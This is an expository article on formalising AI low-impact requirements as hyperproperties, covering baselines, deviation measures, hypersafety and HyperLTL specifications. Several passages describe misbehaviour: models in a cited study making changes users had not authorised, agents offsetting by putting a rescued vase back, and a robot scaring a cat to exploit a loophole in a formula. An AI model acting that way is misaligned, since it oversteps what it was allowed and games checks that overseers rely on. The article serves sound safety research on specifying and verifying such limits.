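# Low-impact requirements as hyperproperties: comparing what an AI does with what would have happened otherwise

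## What is a low-impact requirement, and what does it compare?

A low-impact requirement is a condition on an AI system's behaviour. It holds when the world stays close to how it would have been under some reference behaviour, usually the AI doing nothing. The aim is to rule out large unintended changes without having to list them in advance. AI safety researchers have proposed versions since the mid-2010s, mostly as a penalty in the objective that an AI learns to maximise. The requirement can also serve as a formal specification, a mathematical statement to be proved or refuted about a model of the system. An ordinary specification, such as "the robot never enters the kitchen", concerns one course of events at a time, whereas a low-impact requirement compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. This makes it a hyperproperty, which is a condition on a system's set of possible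 histories as a whole.

### The trouble with listing harms

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual example, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short the electrical sockets or damage the walls, and nobody will think of everything. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an AI optimising it may accept a major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues expected such disruptions to be bad on average because the present state of the world may already reflect what people want.

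*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) considers far more powerful systems. An AI given the goal "filter spam" could achieve it by shutting down the internet. A designer can add safety clauses (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone, don't reduce anyone's happiness), but the list has to grow with the AI's power, because a more powerful system can affect more things. The paper proposes instead requiring that the AI change little overall. An AI under that requirement would filter a few more messages or make a few more paperclips and have little other effect on the world.

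Much less capable systems already cause side effects. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets to eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model made a change that the user had not authorised. For instance, a model asked to reply to a customer about an outage also commented on a linked internal ticket. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% contained such a change. That figure falls to 4.1% if we exclude ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first.

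To get these numbers, Tan, Sun and colleagues listed the changes the user had authorised for each task. A program can then judge each run on its own by checking its changes against the list. This works in an office suite with a few kinds of write operation, but it measures permission rather than harm, and someone has to write the list beforehand. No one could write a complete list for a household robot or an AI that helps to run a power grid, so comparing what the AI does with what would have happened otherwise becomes attractive as a way to cover everything the list would miss.

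### Low impact as a safety specification

Such a clause would have a formal role in guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines by three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. At best, this guarantee is a proof that others can audit; otherwise, it is a bound on the probability of failure. The paper contrasts this approach with testing and red-teaming, which can find failures but can't show that none remain.

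A world model must predict what would happen as a result of a given output from the AI. Without one, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, not whether the outcomes are harmful. A low-impact requirement compares two of these predictions, one for what the AI does and one for the baseline.

The specification is hard to supply. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining one on a scale from no specification at all to one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Below that top level, designers rely on proxies for harm, which are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it. One response is to look for conservative conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is that the AI have no incentive to influence any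 part of the external world. A low-impact clause is weaker, since it allows influence up to a limit. Whether it is sufficient for safety depends on how one measures the change, and it will certainly forbid some large changes that everybody would welcome, so it makes more sense as one clause among several than as the whole specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a specification to use probabilistic temporal logics (formal languages for stating how likely events are over time), causal counterfactual queries, "or even hyperproperties", which reward functions typically cannot express. Low impact fits the last two descriptions because it refers to events that did not happen and relates two histories. They exclude unbounded evaluations of the state of the world, arguing that an AI should be able to satisfy its specification completely, which relieves the pressure to optimise further. A limit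 on deviation meets this condition because an AI that stays within the limit does not satisfy the specification any better by reducing its impact further.

Public money supports this work through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems. Vilkinsons (2026), who leads one of the programme's research areas, reports that ARIA has dropped its plan to fine-tune frontier models for verification-friendly behaviour, because models have advanced so fast that this no longer looks like a precondition for the rest of the programme.

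### Runs, policies and baselines

Most of the literature models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state *s* and action *a*, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be *s*′. Textbook versions also include a reward function, but a specification doesn't need one. A run, or trace, is one complete sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the MDP can go through. A policy is the AI's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on what has happened so far.

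Choices other than the AI's may also remain open, especially people's. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable. They suggest that the world model give only a set of possible behaviours, without assigning them probabilities, and that the verifier prove that the specification holds for all of them. A rule that settles open choices in an MDP is called a scheduler. The AI's policy is one example, and a rule for what the residents of a house do all day is another. Once a scheduler has settled every choice, only chance is left, and the model assigns definite probabilities to sets of runs.

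The baseline is the behaviour with which the AI's actual behaviour is compared. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, assume a "noop" action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. A policy that always takes this action can serve as the baseline. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, instead give the MDP an extra set of transition probabilities for a world without the agent. These two baselines can differ because a robot standing motionless in a doorway still blocks it, while an absent robot does not.

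With a policy and a baseline in hand there are two sorts of run, action runs and baseline runs. A deviation measure *d* is a function that says how far apart two states are, or two whole runs. If sₜ is the state of the action run at time *t* and s′ₜ the state of the baseline run, the requirement in its general form is

d(sₜ, s′ₜ) ≤ ε for every time t,

where ε is the largest deviation that the designer will accept. Variants look only at the final states, or add up the deviation over time as a kind of budget. When the world is random, a policy and a baseline each lead to many possible runs, and the formula does not settle which action run goes with which baseline run.

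Setting ε to zero would usually forbid the task along with its side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), in discussing unavoidable side effects, describes a robot that may dirty a rug by pushing a box over it. A designer can make ε large enough to allow the task or exempt the intended change from the comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein considered exempting the content of the AI's output message. This confines the risk to the message, which may still be very dangerous.

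Marklund and colleagues also compare the two futures, but by how good they are according to the designer's true preferences. An agent's performance is detrimental if it falls below the value of the no-agent future, and more catastrophic the closer it comes to the value of a future unrelated to human preferences. A broken vase is detrimental by this standard but hardly catastrophic. The definition suits theoretical analysis, where one can assume that true preferences exist without writing them down. Low-impact requirements are meant to work without those preferences, and as a result they treat good and bad changes alike.

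### How the proposals developed

Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, whose manuscript bears the date 2015, compares the world in which the AI is switched on with the world in which it never is. To make the second world a real possibility, they imagine that the switch-on signal passes along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call the event that the signal gets through X. From a physical point of view everything the AI does, or fails to do, rearranges particles across the whole future, so a comparison atom by atom would find a vast difference every time. They therefore describe each world *w* by a long vector V(w) of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, millions or even billions of them. Impact is then the largest change in the probability of any such vector:

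R = max over w of | P(V(w) | X) − P(V(w) | not X) |.

The formula compares probabilities instead of particular histories because Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to measure impact by the change one could have predicted. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice over Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by that one vote. The breakfast had an enormous effect, but they did not want to call it high-impact, because many other small things could also have swung such a close election.

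*AI Safety Gridworlds* (late 2017), a suite of small test environments, described comparison with inaction as the common way to measure side effects. Krakovna and colleagues then separated two design choices that earlier proposals had not distinguished, the baseline and the deviation measure, and showed that each can go wrong on its own.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it fails wherever things change by themselves. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and an agent that must keep the world as it was has a reason to take the sushi off the belt. Using inaction from the beginning as the baseline removes that reason, because the customer eats in the baseline world too, but it creates another problem. If the belt instead carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent is rewarded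 for rescuing it, the rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact, because the vase breaks in the baseline world. The agent can remove this deviation by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. A hard limit on deviation would have the same flaw as their penalty, because it would count the intact vase against the agent for the rest of the run.

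They chose a stepwise baseline, which compares the actual world with what would have happened had the agent skipped only its last action. Comparing the two resulting states directly misses delayed effects, such as those of putting a vase on the belt, so one has to let both worlds run on with the agent idle and compare what follows. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, point out that doing nothing can still be a poor standard of harmlessness, since a self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a bend will crash. Amodei and colleagues had seen the problem in 2016, with the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box, and suggested using a known safe policy in place of the null action.

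On the side of the measure, an obvious candidate is how hard it has become to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues found it too crude, because any irreversible act earns the maximum score, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, averages over all states *x* in the state space S the loss in the agent's ability to reach *x*:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0 ).

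R(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already at *x*, decreases with the time the agent needs to reach *x* from *s*, and is 0 if the agent can never reach it. Breaking a hundred vases closes off more states than breaking one, so the measure is higher. Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues developed from an early version of this idea, uses a collection of reward functions instead of reachable states. It counts both gains and losses in the agent's ability to score on them, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring power. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) added a variant that, as Naiff and Goel note, is equivalent to relative reachability when the world is deterministic.

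All of these define impact by what the agent itself can still do. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, looked instead at what others can still do. In their example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and animals cannot cross the oil. The direct route blocks three of the animals' goals, while a plan that includes some cleanup blocks only one.

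Researchers hoped that a general notion of impact would be simpler than human values. Naiff and Goel give a reason to doubt this. If an AI's actions slightly shift the Earth's balance, the planets' orbits will deviate over a billion years, and killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. Someone has to decide which differences matter, so the deviation measure includes part of the values that the requirement was supposed to do without. That part may be much smaller than a full list of harms would need, but no one has shown how small.

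Recent papers still measure impact against a baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares the starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction as baselines and chooses stepwise inaction. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats the side effects of AI agents as something to underwrite. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for designated external things, such as ledgers or production systems, compared with a null action, and the agent cannot freely and immediately undo the change. The contract fixes the default action for comparison beforehand so that an operator can't see the charge first and then pick the default that makes the agent's effect look smallest.

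### The robot, the vase and the cat

For example, a robot has to cross a room that contains a vase and a cat. The cat breaks the vase with probability 0.10 whatever the robot does. The robot can take a short route, on which it breaks a still-intact vase with probability 0.05, independently of the cat, or a long route, on which it never breaks the vase. Under the baseline, the robot stays put. A state records where the robot is and whether the vase is whole, the policy is the choice of route, and the cat's behavior is part of the world model's probabilities.

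## Why can't the requirement be checked one run at a time?

Suppose a verifier has a complete record of one run, in which the robot crosses the room and the vase ends up broken. The verifier can tell from this record whether the robot ever entered the kitchen, but not whether it met a low-impact requirement, because that depends on whether the vase would have broken anyway, and the record contains only what happened. No rewording of the requirement in its general form can remove this dependence. The proof uses four runs and two definitions from computer security.

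### Two ways to satisfy a specification

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a system by the set T of all the runs it can go through. A trace property P is also a set of runs, namely the acceptable ones, and the system satisfies it when every run of the system is acceptable:

T ⊆ P.

One example is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. To decide whether a run belongs to P, one checks whether it contains a network write anywhere after a file read. The system's other runs don't matter.

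A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs. Each member of H is a whole system that the specification accepts, and a system satisfies H when its set of runs is one of those members:

T ∈ H.

One example is the rule that the mean response time over all runs must be at most one second. Whether a system with a slow run meets this rule depends on how fast its other runs are, so no list of acceptable runs can express it. A limit on the mean within each run would be a trace property. Recent work such as *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) still uses both definitions in this form.

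Any trace property P can be rewritten as a hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P, which Clarkson and Schneider call the lift of P. Many hyperproperties can't be rewritten as trace properties, and two easy tests can show this. If T is a subset of P, then removing runs from T leaves a subset of P. If T₁ and T₂ are subsets of P, then so is their union. The lift of P is therefore closed under subsets and unions, and a requirement that breaks either rule is not a trace property.

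### Four runs

Clarkson and Schneider were writing about security and did not consider the side effects of AI, so the argument here applies their definitions to a new case. The action runs and the baseline runs have to be in one set. To arrange this, let every state carry a label that marks its run as an action run or a baseline run. Let the deviation d be 0 if the vase is in the same condition in both states and 1 if it is not, ignoring the label, and let ε be smaller than 1. Four runs start from the same state, apart from the label:

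- *a*, an action run that ends with the vase broken
- *a*′, an action run that ends with the vase intact
- *b*′, a baseline run that ends with the vase broken
- *b*, a baseline run that ends with the vase intact

(In each run where the vase breaks, let it break at the same moment.)

The requirement has to specify which baseline runs an action run must stay close to. In the all-pairs version, each action run must stay close to every baseline run with the same starting state. A system with the runs {*a*, *b*′} passes, since the vase breaks in both. A system with the runs {*a*′, *b*} also passes. The union of the two systems fails, because *a* ends with a broken vase and *b* with an intact one. Trace properties are closed under unions, so the all-pairs version is not a trace property.

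Under the some-match version, each action run needs only one baseline run that stays close to it. The system {*a*, *b*, *b*′} passes because *b*′ matches *a*, but removing *b*′ leaves {*a*, *b*}, which fails. Trace properties are closed under subsets, so the some-match version is not a trace property either.

Both arguments are necessary because each version satisfies the rule that the other breaks. Removing runs from a system only removes pairs, so it can't make the all-pairs version fail. Merging two systems leaves every action run with the match it already had, so it can't make the some-match version fail. Clarkson and Schneider use the subset argument on a security policy called generalized noninterference. For any two runs of the system, the policy requires a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other, so removing runs can break the policy by removing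 that third run.

*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), a paper on secure compilers, repairs a small hyperproperty that is not closed under subsets by also accepting every subset of the sets it already accepts. The same repair would let every system pass the some-match version, because any set of runs can be enlarged into one that passes by adding, for each action run, a baseline run in which the same things happen.

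The cat may break the vase whichever route the robot takes, so all four kinds of run are possible on either route. The all-pairs version therefore rejects the long route, on which the robot never breaks anything, and the some-match version accepts the short route, on which the robot sometimes breaks something. A set of runs shows which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are or whether the robot or the cat caused them. This is a serious weakness of both versions as they stand. It comes from randomness, because without it each starting state has one baseline run and the two versions coincide.

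### How much evidence a violation takes

For trace properties, computer scientists distinguish safety from liveness. A safety property rules out a "bad thing" that happens within finitely many steps and cannot be undone later, such as a network write after a file read. A liveness property requires a "good thing" that remains possible whatever has happened so far, such as an eventual answer to every request. Clarkson and Schneider extend both ideas to hyperproperties by replacing the beginning of one run with a finite set M of finite beginnings of runs.

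A hyperproperty is hypersafety if every system that violates it contains such a set M, and every other system that contains M also violates it. A system contains M if, for each beginning in M, it has a run that starts that way. The hyperproperty is k-safety if M never needs more than k beginnings, so ordinary safety properties are the case k = 1. A hyperproperty is hyperliveness if every such set M is contained in some system that satisfies the requirement. Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah (2019), in *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties*, give an example of 2-safety, the requirement that whenever a fact holds in one run, it holds at the same time in every other run. Two beginnings of two steps each show a violation if the fact holds at both steps of one but only at the first step of the other.

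The all-pairs version of low impact is 2-safety. If a system violates it, some action run and baseline run that start alike have states more than ε apart at some time t. Any system with one run that continues the first run's prefix up to t and another that continues the second's also violates the requirement, because later steps can't change the deviation at t. A budget on the total deviation is also 2-safety. Deviations are never negative, so if their sum exceeds the budget, it does so after finitely many steps.

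*Calculational Design of Hyperlogics by Abstract Interpretation* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which every pair of runs must stand in some fixed relation A. Any requirement of this form is closed under subsets, but whether it is also 2-safety depends on A. Suppose a designer requires that every deviation eventually disappear, so the robot may move a chair as long as it puts the chair back. A chair still out of place after a year does not establish a violation, because the robot could return it later. Only a pair of infinite runs can show a violation. Requiring also that the deviation never exceed ε adds a 2-safety condition to this hyperliveness condition. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety property and a hyperliveness property.

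Whether the requirement is 2-safety can also depend on the deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, is based on which states the agent could still reach. If a fixed world model supplies the reachability values, d is an ordinary function of two states and the argument for 2-safety holds. If reachability is instead inferred from the runs being checked, adding a run may show that a state was reachable after all, and an apparent violation disappears. The reachability values therefore have to come from the model before the check begins.

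Because the requirement is a 2-safety hyperproperty, existing methods for proving safety properties apply to it. Clarkson and Schneider show that any k-safety hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side, a construction known as self-composition.

The some-match version lacks this benefit. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hypersafety requirement is closed under subsets, and this one is not, so it is not hypersafety. It is hyperliveness, because given any finite collection of beginnings, one can continue the action runs in any way and add a baseline run to match each of them. The world model may not permit those added runs, and someone who has the whole model can establish that no match exists, which is impossible to establish only by watching the system.

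Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, use a security policy called initial-state opacity to explain the difficulty. The policy requires every run to look to the public like some run that began in a non-secret state. A monitor that watches the runs as they arrive can never report a violation, because a matching run might still arrive. It usually can't confirm the policy either, because the next run might have no match. The same is true of low impact, with action runs in place of the observed runs and baseline runs in place of the non-secret ones. An operator can't refute the claim that each day with a household robot resembles some day the household might have had without it, however many days of the robot's logs the operator collects.

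A limit on the average deviation over all pairs is hyperliveness for a different reason. Clarkson and Schneider note that adding a run with many quick responses can lower any mean response time. Adding enough runs in which the vase stays intact would likewise bring the average deviation under the limit, however many runs break it. This works only because the average ignores how probable each run is. When the probabilities are known, Clarkson and Schneider write them into the states, so that adding runs cannot change them. They apply this to probabilistic noninterference, which requires each publicly visible history to be equally likely from any two starting states that look the same to the public. This requirement is hypersafety if the number of states is finite. With infinitely many states it need not be, because showing a violation may take infinitely many runs.

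Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, the largest change in the probability of any coarse description of the world, has a similar form with a tolerance added. By the same reasoning, a limit on this measure up to a fixed date is hypersafety in a finite model. It is not 2-safety in general, because showing that the robot raises the chance of a broken vase by more than ε may require collecting a great many of the runs that contribute to that chance.

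### Noninterference, the precedent from computer security

Comparing a run with one in which somebody did nothing is an old idea in security. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, consider a deterministic machine whose users issue commands and see outputs. Let *w* be a sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who gave it. Let G be a group of users, and let p_G(*w*) be the sequence that remains after deleting every command from a member of G. Write ⟦*w*⟧ᵤ for what user *u* sees after the machine has carried out *w*. The group G does not interfere with *u* if

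⟦*w*⟧ᵤ = ⟦p_G(*w*)⟧ᵤ for every sequence *w*.

One can also delete certain commands, whoever gives them, rather than all the commands of certain users. In Goguen and Meseguer's example, these are the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F. If these commands do not interfere with *u*, nobody can use them to change what *u* reads from F. If F did not exist at the start, the machine will continue to report to *u* that it doesn't exist, whatever anyone has done since.

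To apply this to low impact, let G consist of the AI alone and let *u* be someone who looks at the vase. Deleting the AI's commands gives the inaction baseline, so noninterference means that the AI makes no difference to the vase at all.

The first version of *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2008) classified noninterference as hypersafety, and the 2009 version adds that this is true only for deterministic machines. The formula requires that for every run there be some run with no secret commands and the same public events, which has the form of the some-match version. In a deterministic machine, the commands determine everything that follows, so each run has only one candidate match, and a single pair of runs can show a violation. Similarly, if the world model is deterministic and supplies one baseline run for each starting state, the finite beginnings of two runs are enough to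 show a violation of low impact under either version.

The analogy is limited because people in a house react to a robot. Goguen and Meseguer delete G's commands and leave everyone else's in place, as though the other users would have typed the same things anyway. But a resident who finds the robot in the doorway goes round by the garden, and would have used the door if the robot had stayed on its charger. A baseline for low impact has to either include such reactions or deliberately hold them fixed, and the security definition gives no basis for choosing.

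A more basic difference is that noninterference permits no influence, while low impact permits a limited amount. In *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012) study security requirements that limit how much information a program leaks instead of forbidding any leak. They compare a login program, which reveals only whether a guess matches the password, with a program that prints the password. Both violate noninterference, even though any login program has to reveal whether a guess is correct. A rule of zero impact would have the same defect, since leaving a footprint on the carpet would violate it just as starting a fire would.

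The alternative is to measure the leak in bits and set a limit *q*. Noninterference is then the case *q* = 0. One such measure, based on what is called min-entropy, is simple for deterministic programs whose secret is equally likely to take any value: the leak is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs that the program can produce. A limit of *q* bits therefore allows at most 2^*q* outputs, and to refute it one has to exhibit one output too many. The requirement is k-safety with

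k = ⌊2^*q*⌋ + 1.

This gives two runs for *q* = 0 and 1,025 for a limit of 10 bits. If one measures the leak by Shannon entropy instead, which averages over all values of the secret, a fixed limit is not k-safety for any k.

Replacing zero with a nonzero limit can therefore move a requirement into a much harder class. The all-pairs version of low impact avoids this because it limits the distance between two runs, and two runs are enough to show that the distance exceeds ε, whatever ε is. But a designer who measured impact by the number of different outcomes the AI could bring about would face the same growth that Yasuoka and Terauchi found.

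Requiring equality also ensures that two runs that each match the baseline match each other. With a limit of ε, two action runs that each stay within the limit may be 2ε apart, for the usual kinds of distance. Unless ε = 0, changes can also add up over time. Under the stepwise baseline, which restarts the comparison at every step, an AI that moves the world by ε at each of a thousand steps never breaks the limit, but may leave the world 1,000ε from where it started.

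Robustness in engineering is a closer precedent for the tolerance. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) counts it among the hyperproperties and defines it as the guarantee that a system will not stray far from its expected course when something disturbs it, as when wind disturbs a system run by a controller. A low-impact requirement puts much the same condition on the runs, with the world as the system and the AI as the disturbance. The engineer has to meet it by restraining the AI, because they can't redesign the world.

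### Baselines that fit inside a single run

In some cases the comparison does reduce to a trace property. The simplest is to take the starting state as the baseline, so that the requirement becomes

d(sₜ, s₀) ≤ ε for every time t.

Both states belong to the same run, so each run passes or fails on its own, and the requirement is an ordinary safety property. Krakovna and colleagues note that methods for safe exploration, which try to prevent harmful mistakes while an agent learns, commonly use such a constraint by requiring that the agent not make its starting state too hard to reach again.

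This makes checking easy, but the starting state is a poor baseline wherever things change by themselves. In the room with the cat, a run fails if the cat breaks the vase, even though the robot took the long route. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) links each baseline to an assumption about how the environment came to suit its designer. The starting state is the right baseline if someone arranged the objects in it, and inaction is right if someone set up the processes. Stepwise inaction fits an environment whose processes keep readjusting to what the agent does, as people do. A trace property may therefore be adequate for a locked storeroom where only the robot moves things, but it would be a poor choice for a kitchen at breakfast, where people move things too.

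A second possibility is to record the baseline inside the state. Let each state of an enlarged model be a pair (sₜ, s′ₜ), in which sₜ changes according to what the AI does and s′ₜ changes as if the AI had followed the baseline. The deviation can then be calculated from a single state of a single run, and low impact means that no run ever reaches a pair more than ε apart. Clarkson and Schneider mention history variables, a related device that stores the past in the present state so that a rule about the past becomes a rule about the present. Enlarging the model doesn't reduce the computation needed, because each run of the enlarged model consists of two runs of the original. In a random world, the enlarged model must also specify which chance events the two halves share, such as whether the cat that jumps on the table in one half also jumps in the other. The original requirement doesn't specify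 this.

Sometimes one can compute the baseline from the action run without storing anything. Krakovna and colleagues write I(s) for the state that follows *s* in a deterministic environment when the agent does nothing. Under the stepwise baseline, the comparison state at time t is I(sₜ₋₁), so anyone who knows this function can compute that state from the record of the run. Applying the function repeatedly also gives the later states needed to detect delayed effects.

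Chalupa and colleagues have a general version of this idea, in which a specification can include a generator, a function fixed in advance that takes an observed run and constructs the runs to compare it with. Their main example comes from programs in which several processes share data. Each observed history must agree with some history in which the operations happen one after another, though the system itself need never produce such a history. Since a finite history has only finitely many reorderings, a monitor can construct them all and report a violation if none fits. For low impact, the generator would be a simulator of the baseline. If it produces at least every baseline run that the world could have had, and none of them matches the observed action run, then no match exists and the monitor doesn't have to wait for one. Once the generator is fixed, each run passes or fails by itself,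 so the some-match version also becomes a trace property.

For one fixed world model, low impact can be written as a trace property. A verifier can use the model to compute the set B of baseline runs and write it into the specification, and "stays within ε of every run in B" is then a trace property of the action runs. But each model gives a different trace property, so someone has to rewrite the specification whenever the model changes, even if the only change is that the family has bought a second cat. The proof with four runs still holds, because it concerns a single requirement that applies to any system. Guaranteed safe AI needs such a requirement if the specification is to be separate from the world model. Writing B into the specification also doesn't save the verifier any work. To decide whether one action run passes, it still has to search B for a baseline run that is too far away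 or, under the some-match version, for one that is close enough.

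## How is it written and checked when the world model has no probabilities?

To search for a baseline run automatically, a verifier needs a world model with finitely many states and the requirement written in a language that a program can read. The simplest such model, called a transition system, lists the states that can follow each state but leaves out probabilities. For example, the cat may or may not break the vase at each step, and the model doesn't record which is more likely. Deciding whether a transition system satisfies a formula is called model checking.

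Each state has labels, which are facts that hold in it, such as "the vase is whole". In the formulas below, the labels also record what the AI and the outside world did in the step that led to the state.

### Three formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- X φ: φ holds at the next step
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step
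- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step
- φ W ψ: φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does

In LTL, "the robot never enters the kitchen" is written G ¬kitchen. LTL can't compare two runs, because a formula can't refer to a second one. CTL∗ can speak of "every path" and "some path", but Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013) point out in *A temporal logic of security* that only one path is in scope at any place in a formula.

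*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, which names runs so that a formula can compare them. A HyperLTL formula begins with quantifiers, ∀π ("for every run π") or ∃π ("for some run π"), followed by an LTL formula in which each label carries the name of a run. For example, vase_π means that the vase is whole in the current state of π. All the named runs advance together, one step at a time. The paper is about computer security, and the formulas here adapt its policies to low impact.

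The all-pairs version of low impact, restricted to runs with the same outside events, becomes

∀π. ∀π′. (act_π ∧ base_π′ ∧ G(out_π = out_π′)) → G(p_π = p_π′).

The formula means that for every action run and every baseline run, if the outside events are the same at every step, then the protected variables are the same at every step. The labels act and base mark the two kinds of run, out stands for the outside events, and p stands for the protected variables. An equals sign means all the labels in the group have the same truth values in both runs. The formula is modeled on observational determinism, a security policy under which public inputs alone determine public outputs.

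If the cat's jumps count as outside events, the formula distinguishes the robot's two routes, whereas the plain all-pairs version rejected both. On the long route only the cat can break the vase, so runs with the same jumps end with the vase in the same condition. On the short route the robot may break the vase even if the cat never jumps, and comparing that run with the baseline run without jumps reveals a violation.

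The restriction also opens a loophole. If the robot frightens the cat into jumping, the formula compares that run only with baseline runs where the cat jumps anyway, and the vase breaks in those too. A designer should therefore treat something as an outside event only if the AI can't influence it.

The some-match version becomes

∀π. ∃π′. act_π → (base_π′ ∧ G(p_π = p_π′)).

The requirement is that for every action run, some baseline run agrees with it on the protected variables at every step. This adapts noninference, a policy that Clarkson and colleagues write in the same form. Noninference requires each run to have a counterpart that looks the same to the public but in which a dummy value replaces every secret input. For low impact, the "noop" action serves as the dummy value.

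The short route still satisfies this formula. Adding out_π = out_π′ inside the G corrects that, because no baseline run has a broken vase without a jumping cat. The strengthened formula also closes part of the loophole. If the cat always sleeps at night unless the robot wakes it, then no baseline run has the same outside events as a run where the cat jumps at midnight. For that run, the all-pairs formula holds by default, whereas the some-match formula fails.

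The stepwise baseline restarts the comparison at every step, so the second run has to begin in the middle of the first. HyperCTL∗, which Clarkson and colleagues introduced alongside HyperLTL, allows quantifiers inside temporal operators. A newly named run then starts from the current state of the run named just before it. Let pol mean that the AI followed its policy in the last step and idle that it did nothing, and let the model offer both choices in every state. The requirement is

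∀π. (X G pol_π) → G ∀π′. X((idle_π′ ∧ out_π = out_π′) → p_π = p_π′).

Read aloud: take any run in which the AI follows its policy, and stop at any moment. If another run branches off there, with the AI idle for one step and the same outside events, the two next states agree on the protected variables. (If the labels tell all states apart, HyperLTL can imitate this by comparing runs that have been identical so far.)

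To also catch delayed effects, the formula needs two branches from each moment. On one, the AI takes its next action and then stays idle, and on the other it is idle throughout. The protected variables must have the same values on both branches at every step.

### Limits and delays

HyperLTL's labels are only true or false, but its formulas can still express a numerical limit when the model is finite. Suppose five labels encode a thermostat reading from 0 to 31 degrees in binary. Then "the two readings differ by at most 2" is a fixed condition on ten labels, five from each run, and it can replace p_π = p_π′ in any of the formulas.

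A budget on the total deviation needs memory. Finkbeiner's survey shows how to provide it in a formula about error-correcting codes, which counts the steps at which two outputs differ. In the notation used here,

Ham(−1) = false,
Ham(b) = (p_π = p_π′) W ((p_π ≠ p_π′) ∧ X Ham(b − 1)).

Ham(b) holds if the runs differ at no more than b steps. After each difference, a copy of the formula with a limit one lower takes over, and the copy with limit 0 allows no differences. This nesting works as a counter with b + 2 values, namely 0 to b and "exceeded". If the deviation at a step can be several units, the counter adds them and stops once it passes b. For b = 10, the counter needs 12 values, which fit in four binary variables. Deviations that aren't whole numbers have to be rounded, and rounding up is the cautious choice.

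A more serious problem arises when the AI only delays something. Suppose a garden sprinkler switches between on and off at every step, and the robot delays its start by one step. From then on, the two runs differ at every step, so the number of differences eventually exceeds any budget, even though nobody in the garden would notice the delay.

*Asynchronous Extensions of HyperLTL* (Bozzelli, Peron and Sánchez, 2021) proposes two logics that relax the step-by-step comparison. In one of them, Stuttering HyperLTL, a temporal operator can carry a set of formulas and skip every step at which none of them changes its truth value. If that set consists of the protected variables, both sprinkler runs reduce to "off, on, off, on", so they match. Bozzelli and colleagues use such operators to express an asynchronous form of noninterference, for an observer who can see changes but has no clock.

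But an observer without a clock can't tell whether an ambulance came after five minutes or after an hour, so a robot that blocks the drive for an hour would pass. Context HyperLTL, their other logic, can advance some runs while others wait. One fragment of it compares only moments within a fixed distance of each other, so a designer could tolerate a delay of, say, up to ten steps.

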